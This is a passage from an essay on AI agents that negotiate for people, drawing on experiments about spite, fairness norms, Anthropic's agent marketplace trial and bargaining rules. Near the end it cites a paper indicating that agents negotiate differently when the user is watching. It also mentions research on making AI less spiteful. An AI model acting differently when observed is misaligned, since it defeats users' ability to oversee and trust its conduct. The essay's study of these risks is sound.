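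Spite is more dangerous because the damage is the aim. Someone who is ahead and has a β of −0.25 will pay $1 if that destroys more than $5 of another person's money. An agent that shared this preference would look for chances to do so, even unprovoked. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite more broadly, as a terminal preference (one held for its own sake) for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions. They propose work on making AI systems less spiteful partly because it might prevent some of the worst outcomes even if developers fail to make those systems do what people intend.

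People fairly often destroy each other's money in experiments where they can. *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2022) combined 93 studies with 22,200 participants, in which people could reduce someone else's earnings without any prospect of financial gain. They did so in about 30% of decisions and destroyed about 20% of the maximum possible amount. The rate was highest, at 60% of decisions, in vendetta games, where two players take turns to steal from each other at a cost. It was lowest, at 14%, in games of cooperation where players could punish each other and then retaliate.

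These figures include destruction that cost the destroyer nothing and some that was revenge, so they don't mean that 30% of people are spiteful. In the money-burning games, which make up about half of the studies, participants who received less money from the experimenter destroyed more often, which suggests envy. Destruction was also more common when people met only once and when the victim belonged to another group. An agent bargaining with strangers for its principal is often in both situations, so a function fitted to choices made in them could contain a good deal of hostility.

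### What people expect of an agent

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, January 2026) uses Krupka and Weber's method to measure the norms for language models that act for people. It reports two experiments with representative samples. In the first, 1,153 people in the UK rated every way of dividing £10 in a dictator game. Half rated a human dictator's choices, and the others rated those of a language model to which the dictator had delegated the decision.

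People rated an equal split most appropriate in both cases. But they rated eight of the 11 divisions as less appropriate when the model chose them, including every division that favoured the dictator. The largest gap, for giving £4, was 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about a third of the distance between neighbouring answers such as "somewhat" and "very" appropriate.

Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't want models to be ungenerous when the models alone decide. This explains only part of the gap, which was almost as large for an equal split, at 0.20. Some people may simply have disapproved of handing over the decision.

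The second experiment asked 1,505 Americans how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. Their ratings were about the same whether a person or a model acting for a person rejected the offer. They rated rejecting offers of more than half as more appropriate when a model made the offer than when a person did. There was no significant difference for offers of half or less, although the abstract says more broadly that rejecting a machine's offer is more appropriate. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that a very generous offer from a model seems unfair to the person it represents.

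These norms fit an agent that refuses bad offers but doesn't make them. They offer less support for an agent that copies a principal who keeps everything in dictator games, since people judge keeping everything somewhat more harshly in a model than in a person. But the raters were guessing what other people in Britain or America considered appropriate, and were not asked what they would want from their own agent.

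### Agents that bargained for people

The AI company Anthropic tested such agents with real belongings in December 2025 (*Project Deal*, 2026). It gave 69 employees $100 each to spend, and its model Claude interviewed each of them for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then haggled with each other for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

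Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals didn't count. In two of these, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or by the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which were large differences given the median price of $12. Opus also completed about two more deals per person.

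People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. They rated their deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly change the chance of a sale or the price, once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had asked for in their interviews. This doesn't refute the theory of strategic delegation, which requires a commitment that the other side can see, because an aggressive style is not such a commitment. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues at the company that makes the agents, so the market was friendlier than most.

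In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for buyer and seller agents and compared the results with negotiations between people. The agents' results varied at least as much as the humans' and depended systematically on who had written the instructions. In the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), the researchers call the ability to make an agent pursue one's own objective "machine fluency" and suggest that differences in it could be a new source of inequality. An agent might therefore serve one person well and another badly because the second is worse at describing their preferences.

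*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found signs that an agent can benefit the other side too. In groups of three, 243 participants traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Each participant played one game with each of three kinds of help from the same language model: an advisor that suggested moves, a coach that commented on their plans, and a delegate that acted for them. They could ignore the help on any turn.

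In an earlier experiment, groups of people without AI achieved 54% of the maximum possible gain. Access to the delegate was associated with a rise of about eight percentage points. The abstract describes this rise as significant, but it was not significant after correction for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The advisor and the coach made no clear difference. In games with the delegate, even trades that people proposed themselves created more value, which suggests that other players were not simply losing out to those who delegated.

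People without AI did badly partly because they favoured cautious trades and one-for-one chip swaps. These swaps looked fair, but the chips had different values, so the gains weren't necessarily equal. An agent that copied this habit would have left everyone with less than they could have gained. Participants nevertheless preferred the advisor to the delegate for future games (44% to 19%).

### Asking, following norms and fixing the rules

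The most direct alternative to a fitted function is to ask the principal what she wants. An agent could ask the responder whether she would cancel both refunds, which her choices in an ultimatum game can't show. Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from those they would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully, and a good conversation can reveal the difference.

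An agent won't learn everything relevant about its principal from a short conversation. One of the agents in Anthropic's market bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Principals also have reason to exaggerate their demands, so an agent should ask its principal separately what she wants and what it may claim when bargaining. It should treat only the first answer as evidence of her values.

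Letting the user approve each move gives her more control, but people who kept control in the chip game gained little from the AI's advice, perhaps partly because the model took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond. The full title of *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) indicates that user presence changes how agents negotiate. If so, watching the agent work may not be a reliable check either.

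Norms can guide the agent where its principal has said nothing. It could offer half when neither side has earned more, and refuse offers that most people would consider insulting. Relying on norms also avoids one problem with asking principals for their preferences, which is that they can exaggerate. But norms differ between countries, as the 60-country study of fairness ideals found, so two agents that each follow their own principal's norms can still make incompatible demands, such as 60% and 55% of the same sum.

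A fixed bargaining rule settles the division for both sides. The Nash bargaining rule, for example, maximises the product of the two parties' gains. If both care only about money and would get nothing without a deal, it splits $100 equally. If one of them claims an α of 4, the split stays equal, so she gains nothing by overstating her envy. She can gain by overstating what she would get without a deal. If she claims she could get $20 elsewhere, the rule gives her $60, so someone has to check such claims. An equal split of the gains also ignores who did more to produce them, which mattered to most of the Norwegian students.

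Markets with many traders need other rules. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that existing protocols let agents reach and pay for a resource but don't settle who gets it when several agents want it. It points to mechanisms such as the double auction, in which buyers and sellers submit prices and a rule decides who trades. It cites *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulated agents haggling over consumer products, as evidence that outcomes can be systematically imbalanced without such a mechanism.

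People who can't agree on what is fair might still agree on a less harmful way to settle a dispute when bargaining fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the parties' bargaining strategies that leave everyone better off whatever their original strategies were. Clifton gives a simple example in which a lottery replaces a war. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each, and both know that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war. War would do 20 worth of damage to each, so on average they would end up with 40 and 20. If they instead let a random draw with the same odds decide, they would average 60 and 40.

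Two agents with demands of 60% and 55% could similarly agree in advance to split the money equally if they reached a deadlock. This works if the demands are only a bargaining position and both principals would rather have $50 than nothing. It fails if the demands are the principals' real ideals and the agents faithfully apply an α of 4 measured from them. The agent with the 60% ideal then gives an equal split a utility of 0.5 − 8 × 0.1 = −0.3, which is worse than no deal. Before agreeing to any fallback, an agent therefore has to know whether its principal really prefers nothing to half the money or only wants the other side to think so.
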